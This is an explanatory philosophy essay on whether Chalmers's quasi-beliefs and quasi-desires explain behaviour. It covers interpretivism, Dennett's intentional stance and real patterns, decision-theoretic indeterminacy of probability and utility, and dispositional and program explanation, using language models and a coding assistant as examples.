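# Can quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires explain behaviour?

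## What are quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires?

People usually explain what someone does by citing what that person believes and wants. For example, Sydney walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) use this example in *Belief*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, to introduce folk psychology, the everyday understanding of why people act as they do. In general, a person who desires some outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will perform that action, all else equal. Thinkers as different as Hume and Freud expected any good theory of human action to rely on beliefs and desires. Stich calls this expectation the belief-desire thesis in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*.

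The philosopher David Chalmers wants to give explanations of the same form for systems that may have no mind. His main case is the large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He observes that when a model works with someone on a puzzle, we naturally interpret it as wanting to help and believing that its answer is the solution. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether a language model really wants or believes anything. Chalmers proposes to explain what the model does using quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires instead, which he defines by behaviour.

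### Attitudes and theories of attitudes

Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which are stances that someone takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form of an attitude report as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude, and P is a sentence expressing the proposition. For example, if Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and someone else doubts or fears that it does, they have different attitudes towards the same proposition.

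Representationalists hold that such a report is true only if the subject has an inner state that carries the content of the attitude and helps to cause behaviour. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, and something in Kai's head comes to stand for that fact. It stays in memory for days, until a video about molluscs calls it up and Kai's daughter hears the fact from Kai. Representationalists differ over the format of these states. Jerry Fodor thought that people store sentences in an inner "language of thought", and others have argued for something more like a map. They agree that the stored state must also be available for inference and planning in the way that beliefs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view.

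Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role. For belief, Mandelbaum and Ballarini list conditions on input (what typically causes a belief, such as seeing rain), on output (what the belief leads people to do) and on the belief's interactions with other mental states. An input-output functionalist drops the third condition and holds that a system's inputs and outputs alone determine which mental states it has. Other functionalists think the internal processing matters too, so two systems that behave alike could have different beliefs. A state identified by its role in this processing is a computational state. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between behavioural and computational levels of description in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious.

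Interpretivism, which many authors call interpretationism, is the theory closest to Chalmers's proposal. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who calls treating something as a rational agent "the intentional stance". *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes their view as the claim that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving, in words and otherwise, in a way that can suitably be interpreted as rational given those beliefs and desires. The Stanford entry illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. Nobody knows what is in his head, but it still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

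Interpretivists ascribe attitudes in sets because a single attitude has no characteristic behaviour of its own. For example, someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and wants to stay dry. An observer therefore needs an interpretation scheme, a set of rules for inferring attitudes from behaviour. The scheme usually includes the assumption that the subject is roughly rational.

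Interpretivists use different tests for whether a system has beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether the hypothesis that a system is rational and has certain attitudes explains its behaviour well. People pass this test, but apples don't. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a version from Goldstein and Lederman that requires the hypothesis to predict the system's actions sufficiently well. Predicting behaviour is different from explaining it, and the difference will matter for quasi-beliefs.

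### Chalmers's definition

Chalmers proposes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which Chandaria and colleagues list as a 2026 manuscript on PhilArchive. He starts from interpretivism, the theory that behaving interpretably is enough for believing. He grants that if this theory is true, language models plausibly have beliefs and desires. But he regards it as very controversial, because most philosophers doubt that interpretable behaviour is enough. He therefore uses the interpretivist's definition to define quasi-belief instead of belief, and calls his view quasi-interpretivism. A system quasi-believes a proposition p if it is "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p" under an appropriate interpretation scheme (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Quasi-desire works the same way, and "quasi-attitude"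 can serve as the general word.

Chalmers's definition is a stipulation about how he will use a new word. Interpretivism, as a theory of belief, has to fit something that existed before the theory, so a critic can refute it by describing a system that acts like a believer but believes nothing. That system would not be a counterexample to Chalmers's definition, which allows for quasi-belief without belief.

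Because the definition is a stipulation, nobody learns anything about language models from it alone. Chalmers also makes two substantive claims, either of which could be false. The first is that language models are in fact interpretable in the required way. The second is that quasi-attitudes, even if they fall short of genuine attitudes, can still explain some of what beliefs and desires explain.

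He uses the example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, equipped with a map to show how little a quasi-belief requires. Its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes the apartment occupies a certain space and desires to traverse that space, so by the definition it has that quasi-belief and that quasi-desire. Quasi-beliefs can also be false. If the Roomba keeps steering around a now-empty spot where a chair stood last week, an observer would ascribe to it the false quasi-belief that something is in the way.

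The vacuum cleaner also shows why the definition includes the word "appropriate". An observer could interpret the machine as wanting a filthy floor and believing that its brushes spread dirt, and this interpretation would fit every movement it makes. A scheme that requires beliefs to respond to evidence excludes this interpretation, at least for a machine whose sensors register less dirt after each pass. Without such a constraint, the definition would exclude almost nothing, because an observer who can choose the desires freely can make nearly any belief fit nearly any behaviour.

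### What the definition leaves open

Someone who ascribes a quasi-belief to a system leaves open three claims that ascribing a belief usually implies. One of these claims could be true of a system while another is false.

A system with quasi-beliefs may or may not have a real mind. Chalmers writes that quasi-beliefs need not involve "humanlike mental states or any mental states at all". A vacuum cleaner can have them, for example, though few people would credit it with a mental life. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini, much of the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a strongly behavioural view of belief, or in a merely parasitic sense. They think language models challenge that verdict, because a system that represents the world in complex enough ways might count as a believer on a wider range of theories. The case for real belief is thus much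 stronger for a language model than for a vacuum cleaner, even though both can have quasi-beliefs.

**Phenomenal.** The system may or may not have phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. Philosophers isolate this question by imagining a zombie, a creature that matches a conscious person in its physical make-up, functioning or behaviour, though there is nothing it is like to be one. A zombie Sydney walks to the fridge exactly as Sydney does, so she has the quasi-belief that there is beer in it. Whether she also has the belief is a harder question, which *The Mental Lives of Zombies* takes up for cognition in general. The answer depends on the theory of belief. Some philosophers count dispositions to have certain feelings, such as disappointment when the fridge is empty, among the marks of belief, and a zombie has no such feelings, while others separate belief from feeling. *Deflating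 Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest case for crediting language models with beliefs and desires, because these states can be understood in metaphysically undemanding terms, but urges more caution about conscious experience.

The system may or may not contain a **representational** state, meaning one that represents the world as being some way and can therefore be true or false. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two conditions on which theories have converged: the state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Because the state must also be capable of error, many theorists add that it should have the function of tracking that thing.

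The Roomba's map is a decent candidate, because the machine builds it from sensor readings and steers by it, and the map can be out of date. But the definition of a quasi-belief doesn't depend on the map. A second machine could have no map, only an enormous table that lists the next turn of the wheels for every possible sequence of sensor readings. If it would move exactly as the Roomba does in every apartment, an observer would have the same grounds for interpreting it, so it would have the same quasi-beliefs, even though no part of it represents the sofa.

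Inner content can also occur without belief. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this guides the bacteria down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. Fred Dretske, a leading representationalist, thought the magnets represent the direction of the safer water. But he did not think the bacteria had beliefs, because they lack the integrated set of representational systems, shaped by learning, that he thought belief requires.

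### Two uses of "quasi"

Chalmers uses "quasi-" only to leave open whether a system has beliefs and desires. In ordinary English the prefix often suggests something that falls short of the real thing, so saying that a chatbot quasi-believes something can also mean that it doesn't really believe it. But Chalmers writes that quasi-interpretivism "does not say anything about whether LLMs have beliefs and desires". The announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, in which he presented the paper, describes the models as "at least" quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and "at least" would make no sense if having a quasi-belief ruled out having a belief.

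His definition has the same consequence. Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge and can be interpreted as believing it, so she has both the belief and the quasi-belief. If interpretivism is true, every quasi-belief is a belief, whereas if representationalism is true, a quasi-belief comes with a belief only where a suitable inner state underlies the behaviour. Anyone who says that a language model has *mere* quasi-beliefs is therefore rejecting interpretivism and needs to argue for that.

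The two meanings are easily confused. Congdon explains correctly that the definition is stipulative, but then writes that philosophers must eventually determine whether a language model has "a quasi-belief or an actual belief". On Chalmers's definition, a model can have both, so the remaining question is whether a model that has the quasi-belief also has the belief.

It is literally true that the Roomba quasi-desires to cross the room if its behaviour is interpretable as desiring to cross the room, and false if it is not. Saying so is therefore not a pretence. This differs from the fictionalist position that Millière and Buckner describe, on which it is useful to pretend that language models have attitudes, with no commitment to the existence of those attitudes.

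Researchers can take the same neutral position without using the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". Smolin and Wilder set aside whether interpretivism is right about what beliefs are and ask whether ascribing beliefs to a language model lets an observer predict its next decisions. Economists and computer scientists can test this without resolving philosophers' disagreements about minds.

However, leaving open whether a system has real beliefs does not show that its quasi-beliefs explain anything. Lederman and Mahowald's interpretivist makes good explanation part of the test for having an attitude. Chalmers requires only interpretability, and an observer might be able to describe a machine in terms of beliefs and desires without learning why it moves. So it has to be shown that quasi-attitudes explain behaviour at all. If they do, it is still unclear whether the explanation should be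 called psychological when the system may have no psychology. The two vacuum cleaners also raise the question of what such an explanation misses, since they share quasi-beliefs but work very differently inside.

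## How does a quasi-belief explain an action?

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant for a script that watches a folder and reports each new file, without mentioning an operating system. The assistant writes one that relies on inotify, a file-watching facility that Linux has and Windows and macOS lack. The script's file paths begin with /home, as they usually do on Linux, and the assistant tells the programmer to install a missing library with apt, a tool that comes with several versions of Linux. We would naturally say that the assistant thinks it is writing for Linux. Someone who doubts that it thinks anything can say that it quasi-believes this.

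The explanation takes four steps. The observer starts with the assistant's behaviour, here the script, the paths and the installation advice, and the requests that prompted it. She then applies an interpretation scheme. A minimal scheme assumes that a system's beliefs fit the information it has received, and that its actions would serve its desires if those beliefs were true. Using this scheme, she ascribes to the assistant a quasi-belief that the script will run on Linux and a quasi-desire to supply code that works. Finally, she predicts what it will do next. Suppose the programmer now wants the script to start whenever the computer boots. Most Linux machines usually do this with a configuration file for a program called systemd, while Macs use launchd and Windows uses Task Scheduler. She therefore predicts that the assistant will write a systemd file, other things being equal.

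Deriving the action requires both the quasi-belief and the quasi-desire. An assistant with the same quasi-belief but a quasi-desire to sabotage the programmer would have a reason to write for Windows. Chalmers's puzzle-solving model likewise gives a solution because it quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that this solution would help most.

The phrase "other things being equal" is there because the assistant has other quasi-attitudes that could interfere. It might quasi-believe that the script will run in a container, a stripped-down environment that often lacks systemd, or quasi-desire to keep the code portable because the programmer asked for that an hour ago. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) gives the simpler case of a thirsty animal that can see water. The animal will go to the water unless it believes that a predator is waiting there. But the qualification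 makes failed predictions easier to excuse. An observer needs separate evidence for whatever interfered, such as the earlier request for portable code, because inventing a new quasi-desire after each failed prediction explains nothing.

Quasi-beliefs can also explain failures. If the programmer in fact has a Mac, the script will crash. The observer can explain that the assistant quasi-desired to supply working code but failed because its quasi-belief about the operating system was false. She also expects that mentioning the Mac would correct this quasi-belief, and that the assistant would then change the file-watching call, the paths, the installation advice and the start-up file, because they all depended on it.

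### The intentional stance

Dennett built his theory of belief around this procedure. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do, and Frankish applies them to language models. An observer taking the physical stance calculates the system's next state from its present state and the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice for a network with billions of parameters. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the system will do what its makers built it to do, so she can predict that a chatbot will give a suitable reply, but not which reply. Frankish compares her to someone using a model trained on a language she can't read, who would know that the answers would be suitable but have no idea what they would be.

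An interpreter who takes the intentional stance works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its needs, its history and what it can perceive. She then predicts that it will do what is rational in light of them. Frankish tried this with ChatGPT in a conversation about the novelist Balzac. ChatGPT said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and when Frankish asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, it said he had not. An interpreter who had ascribed the belief about Berdychiv would have expected that answer. One short conversation is weak evidence about language models in general, but it illustrates the method.

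Dennett holds that an observer should take the intentional stance only where it lets her make predictions she could not feasibly make otherwise, and that she should ascribe no richer content than those predictions require. For example, it can be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting a certain state and acting when it believes the state is wrong. But a thermostat can't distinguish rooms and boilers from anything else, so the observer has no grounds for ascribing beliefs about them to it. Similarly, the coding assistant's use of inotify is evidence for a quasi-belief about Linux, and its use of apt narrows this to the family of Linux systems that includes Debian and Ubuntu. Nothing so far favours Ubuntu over Debian, so the observer should not ascribe a quasi-belief about either one specifically.

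Quasi-interpretivism does not go as far as Dennett, who counts any system as a believer in the fullest sense if its behaviour can be predicted reliably and voluminously in this way.

### Real patterns

An observer could also keep a record of everything the assistant has written and ascribe nothing to it. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses printed dots to explain what she would lose. He takes frames of 900 dots and fills each row with ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, which makes a row of black bars. He then adds random noise, which changes some of the dots. The least efficient description of a frame, which Dennett calls the bit map, reports every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions often takes fewer. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so a frame with nine wrong dots needs roughly 90 bits for the exceptions and a few more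 for the rule. The list grows with the noise, and in Dennett's noisiest frame the rule saves nothing. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has found that description.

An observer cannot compress every frame by giving it a name such as "F", because a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long, as long as the frames themselves. A similar suspicion applies to the coding assistant, since "It quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux" is short only because the observer already knows a great deal about Linux. However, she uses that knowledge to interpret every programmer and every program she meets, so she does not have to count it again for each one. By contrast, a scheme made to fit a single assistant's record would have to contain most of the record. Millhouse (2021) addresses this problem by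 proposing that a physical system instantiates a pattern well only if a short program can compute the interpretation under which the system has that pattern.

Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the whole grid without error. But one could in principle build a computer out of about ten trillion of these cells and have it play chess. An observer who recognises the chess player can then predict the grid by working out White's best move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break it. People accept the same risk of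 error to save work when they predict that someone will duck a thrown brick without tracing the light from the brick to the eye.

A description that compresses old data may still fail on new data. But a list of the assistant's last two hundred replies gives no prediction about the start-up file by itself, because it contains nothing about requests the assistant has never received. The hypothesis about Linux yields a prediction because it connects start-up files with the paths and library calls already on the list. Dennett's practical test is whether someone could get rich by betting on the next item. He remarks that astrologers have made money from their patterns only by selling them. Winning the bets would not settle the separate dispute over whether the pattern causes the behaviour.

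An ascription of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires also has to explain behaviour better than the alternatives do. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* compares explanations by belief and desire with the view that a language model only transmits what people have written, as a library does. Sometimes a model makes up a name for a new object and keeps using it, although no text it learned from used that name for that object. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the library view has to become more complicated to handle such cases, and that it then predicts less than the hypothesis that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions.

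### Charity and rationality

Patterns depend on an interpretation scheme, which needs assumptions about what is reasonable. Davidson argued that interpreters must be charitable and assume that the subject's beliefs are mostly true and largely consistent, because otherwise they could not tell an odd belief from an odd desire or a misunderstood word.

David Lewis separated two parts of this assumption. The first is that the attitudes an interpreter ascribes should give the subject good reasons for what it does. The second is that the subject should have roughly the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable after a life like its own. Only the second excludes the interpretation on which the vacuum cleaner wants a filthy floor. Lewis thought that decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, makes the everyday version of these assumptions precise. In a passage quoted in *Mentalism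 versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016), he describes the theory as "a systematic exposition of the consequences of certain well-chosen platitudes".

Dietrich and List illustrate charity with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who can have a large, a medium or a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is no longer on offer, the guest takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples produces both choices, because the guest takes medium over small on one occasion and small over medium on the other. The obvious explanation is that polite guests don't take the biggest apple, so it would be uncharitable to call the guest irrational. But charity still leaves several hypotheses that fit the same choices. The guest might be following a rule of manners, seeking the host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences about which apple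 to have in which company.

### Two interpretations of an umbrella

Davidson was not troubled that a person could have several good interpretations. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without disagreeing about it. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem. He imagines that Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well in the long run, but they sometimes disagree, perhaps even about whether she will kill herself, and each treats his own wrong predictions as noise. Dennett holds that if there is no pattern in who predicts correctly when they disagree, there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation right.

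Interpretations can also conflict without ever making different predictions. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. One observer thinks she gives rain a 20% chance, and that having the umbrella in the rain would add 10 units of utility (a number for how much she wants an outcome), while carrying it on a dry day would lower her utility by 2. Another observer thinks she gives rain a 50% chance but cares less about getting wet and more about the nuisance of carrying the umbrella.

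| | 20% interpretation | 50% interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the umbrella if it rains | 10 | 4 |
| Gain weighted by the chance of rain | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Cost of the umbrella if it stays dry | 2 | 3.2 |
| Cost weighted by the chance of dry weather | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 |

On both interpretations, she weighs 2 against 1.6 and takes the umbrella. To get from the 20% interpretation to the 50% one, the observer multiplies every utility in the rain by 0.4 (0.2 divided by 0.5) and every utility in dry weather by 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5). These changes cancel the changes in probability, so every option keeps the same weighted value. Watching her choose between umbrellas, raincoats and taxis would therefore not help the observer decide between the two interpretations. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) generalises this method. An interpreter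 can replace the probability *p* of each state of the world with any other probability *q*, so long as neither is zero, and multiply the utilities in that state by *p*/*q*. Utilities that vary in this way with the state of the world are called state-dependent.

A bet seems to distinguish between the two interpretations. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that people reveal how probable they think an event is by the bets they would accept on it. Suppose someone offers to sell the woman a $3 ticket that pays $10 if it rains. She would gain $7 if it rains and lose $3 otherwise. If she gives rain a 20% chance, her expected loss is $1 (0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1), and she should refuse. If she gives it a 50% chance, her expected gain is $2 (0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 2), and she should accept.

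This calculation assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to her, which is harmless for such small sums. It also assumes that a dollar is worth as much to her in the rain as in dry weather. If she refuses the ticket, a defender of the 50% interpretation can reply that a dollar is worth 0.4 units to her when it rains and 1.6 when it doesn't. The ticket's expected utility is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 7 − 0.5 × 1.6 × 3, which is −1 again, so the 50% interpretation also predicts that she refuses.

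It would be silly to say of most people that money is worth four times as much to them on a dry day. But bets alone can't show that this is silly, and in some cases it isn't obvious which prize keeps its value. Baccelli gives an example with two currencies, which we can call crowns and marks. A crown buys one mark if it rains but only half a mark if it stays dry. A woman is indifferent between a bet that pays ten crowns if it rains and one that pays ten crowns if it stays dry. An observer who assumes that crowns are worth the same to her in either weather will conclude that she gives rain an even chance. In marks, the first bet pays ten and the second pays five, so an observer who assumes that marks keep their value will conclude that she gives rain a chance of one third.

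### What Savage proved

The umbrella problem limits what an interpreter can learn from a famous result of the statistician Leonard Savage. He proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, she chooses as though she were maximising expected utility. Results of this kind are known as representation theorems. When there are finitely many states of the world *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the value of an act *f* is

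$$v(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i)\,u(f(s_i)),$$

where *f*(*sᵢ*) is what she gets from the act in state *sᵢ*, *p* is a probability and *u* is a utility. She prefers one act to another exactly when its value is higher.

Savage also proved that only one probability function fits a person's choices if the utility of each outcome is the same in every state, and that the utility function is then fixed except for its zero point and its unit, as on a temperature scale. An observer needs that assumption to read off her beliefs, however much data he has about her choices. One of Savage's conditions resembles the assumption but does not guarantee it. According to *Context-dependent Utilities*, the condition requires that a preference between two acts with constant outcomes does not depend on which event occurs. For example, if she prefers tea to coffee given rain, she must also prefer tea given dry weather.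 This concerns only the order of her preferences, and multiplying all the utilities in one state by a positive number leaves the order unchanged. The 50% interpretation therefore satisfies the condition as well as the 20% interpretation does. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that state-independent utility is a convention, which evidence about choices cannot refute.

Savage proved that an interpreter can describe a person whose preferences satisfy his axioms as maximising expected utility, but not that the probabilities in the description are her beliefs, let alone that she calculates with them. *Realism and representations in decision theory* considers changes to the probability function. If the interpreter multiplies every probability by ten, every expected utility becomes ten times larger, and the order of the person's options stays the same. More complicated distortions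 also preserve the order, provided that the interpreter changes the rule for combining probability with utility to compensate.

Choices can sometimes reveal more when people can influence which state comes about, because the probabilities then depend on the act they choose. Baccelli points out that a change of utilities that preserves the value of one act will then usually alter the value of another, so choices can show which interpretation is wrong. Some alternatives to expected utility theory have the same feature even when people have no such influence. But these solutions assume that utilities do not also vary with the act. The problem remains in the classical theory, where the probabilities are the same for every act.

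An interpreter who follows Davidson and Lewis can use evidence other than choices. If the woman has just heard a forecast that gave rain a 20% chance, the principle of charity favours the 20% interpretation. The interpreter can also ask her. Chalmers's definition allows both kinds of evidence, because it concerns behaviour in general under an appropriate scheme. If the scheme still permits both interpretations, the interpreter should cite only what they have in common, which is that she took the umbrella because the prospect of getting wet outweighed the nuisance of carrying it. The interpreter should not add that she thought rain as likely as not. Similarly, the coding assistant might write for Linux because it gives Linux a high probability, or because it counts a failure on Linux as worse than a failure on a Mac.

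### Are utilities psychological?

Economists disagree about whether economics should be concerned with the probability a person really assigns to rain. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argue that economics is about choices. Dietrich and List attribute to them the claims that economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices, that theories which imply the same choices are equivalent, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. Noahpinion (2015), an economics blog, quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's argument against using other kinds of evidence, such as brain scans. If a new theory based on brain scans predicts new choices, economists can test it by observing choices, and if it doesn't, it makes no difference to economics.

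Gul and Pesendorfer are right that facts about one subject need not bear on a theory of another. An economist writing on Econlib (2006) agrees, since no study of cats could refute a theorem about prime numbers, but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition. If theories that imply the same choices are equivalent, the 20% and 50% interpretations are the same theory written in two ways. At least as far as economics is concerned, the woman then has no real probability of rain that one interpretation could get right and the other wrong.

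Dietrich and List call this view behaviourism. They defend mentalism, according to which preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise use only evidence about choices and still treat it as a sign of something else, which is what the phrase "revealed preference" suggests. Dietrich and List also argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories posit, and that the best economic theories posit things that play the role of preferences and beliefs. They side with Gul and Pesendorfer against economists who want to replace these with brain processes.

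The comparison with archaeology works, but the argument from the best theories supports less than it may appear to. Dietrich and List hold that a theory is committed only to what is present in all its admissible models, which are the acceptable ways the world could be if the theory is true. If both interpretations of the umbrella are admissible, the theory may be committed to the woman having some degree of belief in rain, but not to that degree being 20%. To say more than that, an economist needs other evidence, and Dietrich and List recommend collecting it, including what people say about their reasons.

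*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* replies that there is no sharp line between mentalism and behaviourism. Dietrich and List treat a state as mental because of the role it plays, but the paper argues that hypotheses about such roles reduce to hypotheses about how people are disposed to respond to their circumstances. If so, an economist who ascribes a preference because of its role is ascribing something very close to a quasi-desire. Dietrich and List could answer that playing the role is only a sign of a mental state, and that having one may involve more. But they would then need to explain what else a preference involves, and the mathematics of choice does not explain this.

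## Is this an explanation or only a redescription?

Chalmers defines a quasi-belief by behaviour that an observer can interpret as belief. If the observer then uses the quasi-belief to explain that behaviour, the explanation seems circular. Molière made fun of this mistake in *The Imaginary Invalid*, where examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep. They applaud when he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", which is only a learned name for a power to put people to sleep.

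Against the coding assistant that wrote a systemd file, the objection runs as follows:

1. To quasi-believe that one is writing for Linux is to behave in a way that an observer can interpret as believing it.
2. Writing the systemd file is part of that behaviour.
3. Nothing explains itself, even in part.
4. So the quasi-belief does not explain why the assistant wrote the file.

Revealed preference theory in economics has the same problem in its strictest form, which defines a person's preferences by her choices. *What does it mean to have a mind?*, a blog post on AI psychology, points out the odd consequence that nobody can choose something she doesn't prefer. If the dinner guest took the medium apple, he preferred it by definition, so saying that he took it *because* he preferred it adds no information. The post recommends the term "as-if" states over "quasi-beliefs", because such states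 are in some sense only ways of talking about behaviour.

The second premise depends on what counts as behaviour. If behaviour means everything the assistant ever actually does, it includes the systemd file, and the explanation is circular. But the two vacuum cleaners share their quasi-beliefs because they *would* move alike in every apartment, including apartments they never enter. On this reading, having a quasi-belief means having certain dispositions, and the assistant had them before the programmer asked about start-up.

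Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, discusses a different circularity, one in definitions. A behaviourist might define believing something as being disposed to assert it when asked. But people keeping a secret don't assert what they believe, so the definition has to mention desires, and a definition of desire has to mention beliefs. Functionalists avoid the circle by defining all the states at once, as whichever inner states have certain causal relations to each other, to inputs and to behaviour. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can do this too if they may refer to the physical bases of dispositions. Chalmers doesn't need this solution because he takes the ordinary notion of belief for granted.

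### Davidson's demand

Philosophers argued about redescription long before language models. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. On a popular version of this view, the reason explains the kneeling by redescribing it as the start of a proposal.

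Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that this leaves out what "because" means. Suppose a woman wants to see an old friend and to annoy her former husband, and could do both by going to a party. Each desire makes sense of her going, but she may have gone only to see the friend. Davidson concluded that the reason for which someone acts must be a cause of the action. *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013) describes the resulting theory: an intentional action is a bodily movement caused by a mental event or state, so explanations by reasons are causal explanations.

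The same question arises for the coding assistant. Suppose the programmer had also mentioned studying for an exam on systemd. The assistant could then have written the file because it quasi-believed that the machine ran Linux, or because it quasi-believed that the programmer wanted practice. Both interpretations fit the file, so an observer who checks only for fit can't tell which one explains it.

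Davidson's opponents also argued that reasons are logically connected to actions, whereas a cause must be distinct from its effect. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, illustrates Davidson's answer with a visit to the dentist. We can describe a patient's pain as the event that the drilling caused, which links the two by definition, but the drilling and the pain are still separate events. So the verbal link between "quasi-belief" and behaviour is not enough to make the explanation empty. The critic has to show that "quasi-belief" picks out nothing distinct from the behaviour.

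Davidson's own theory also has a gap here. Speaks quotes Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement and would have justified it, but he did not let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the belief and desire have to cause it "in the right way", and Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'.

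### Explaining by dispositions

Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) Davidson was partly arguing against, thought that explanations by belief need not cite a hidden event. A glass may break because a stone hit it, and also because it was brittle. Calling it brittle describes how it would respond to stones, hammers and falls, not another event that happened to it. Ryle treated belief similarly. In a passage quoted in Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he writes that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin is prone to "skate warily, to shudder", to imagine disasters and to warn other skaters.

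Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, compares having an attitude to having a personality trait. Being extraverted is just being sufficiently disposed to enjoy parties, talk a lot, take the lead in company and so on. He calls such an account superficial, meaning that it identifies the trait with a pattern in what we ordinarily notice about people, not with whatever underlies that pattern. The patterns he identifies with beliefs include feelings, such as surprise at finding the beer gone when you believed there was some. Chalmers's patterns include only behaviour, so a quasi-belief resembles the behavioural part of a belief as Schwitzgebel understands it.

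Appealing to dispositions answers the circularity charge fairly well. The assistant's use of inotify and apt showed a disposition to write for Linux, and the systemd file was a new case of it. The assistant would have had the quasi-belief even if the programmer had never asked about start-up. It could also have had the quasi-belief but not written the file, for instance if it quasi-desired to keep the code portable. Or it could have written the file without the quasi-belief, because the programmer asked for one by name. So the explanation could have been false, unlike the revealed-preference theorist's explanation of the apple choice. Even the dormitive virtue explanation isn't completely empty, since it implies that the opium, and not the late hour, made the patient sleepy.

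A disposition explains little, however, if the observer tailors it to the behaviour. "It was disposed to write exactly these files" only restates the behaviour, just as Molière's doctor only restates that opium causes sleep when he credits its "dormitive virtue". Smolin and Wilder face a mathematical form of this problem in trying to summarise a model's view of a question as a single number, its degree of belief. If they allowed any relation between the number and the model's answers, one number could encode arbitrary behaviour. They therefore require, among other things, that the model become more likely to take an action as its degree of belief in the relevant state rises. With a restriction like this, the ascription can fail to fit the model's behaviour.

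A further question is whether a disposition causes the behaviour that reveals it. Schlosser assumes that each behavioural disposition has a causal basis, as a glass is fragile because of its molecular structure. One could then say that the structure, not the fragility, causes the glass to break. Schwitzgebel doesn't commit himself. He writes in a note that it would suit him if dispositions caused their manifestations, but that if a vase's fragility doesn't cause it to break, we are mistaken about vases as well as about beliefs.

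### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in "Program Explanation" (1990) that a property can explain an effect without itself producing it. Suppose someone heats water in a sealed flask until it boils and the glass cracks. Particular molecules struck the glass hard enough to crack it. The temperature made it nearly certain that some molecules would do so, but it did not strike the glass. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking, much as a computer program ensures a result that the circuits then produce. We also learn from the temperature, but not from the history of those molecules, that others would have cracked the flask if those had missed.

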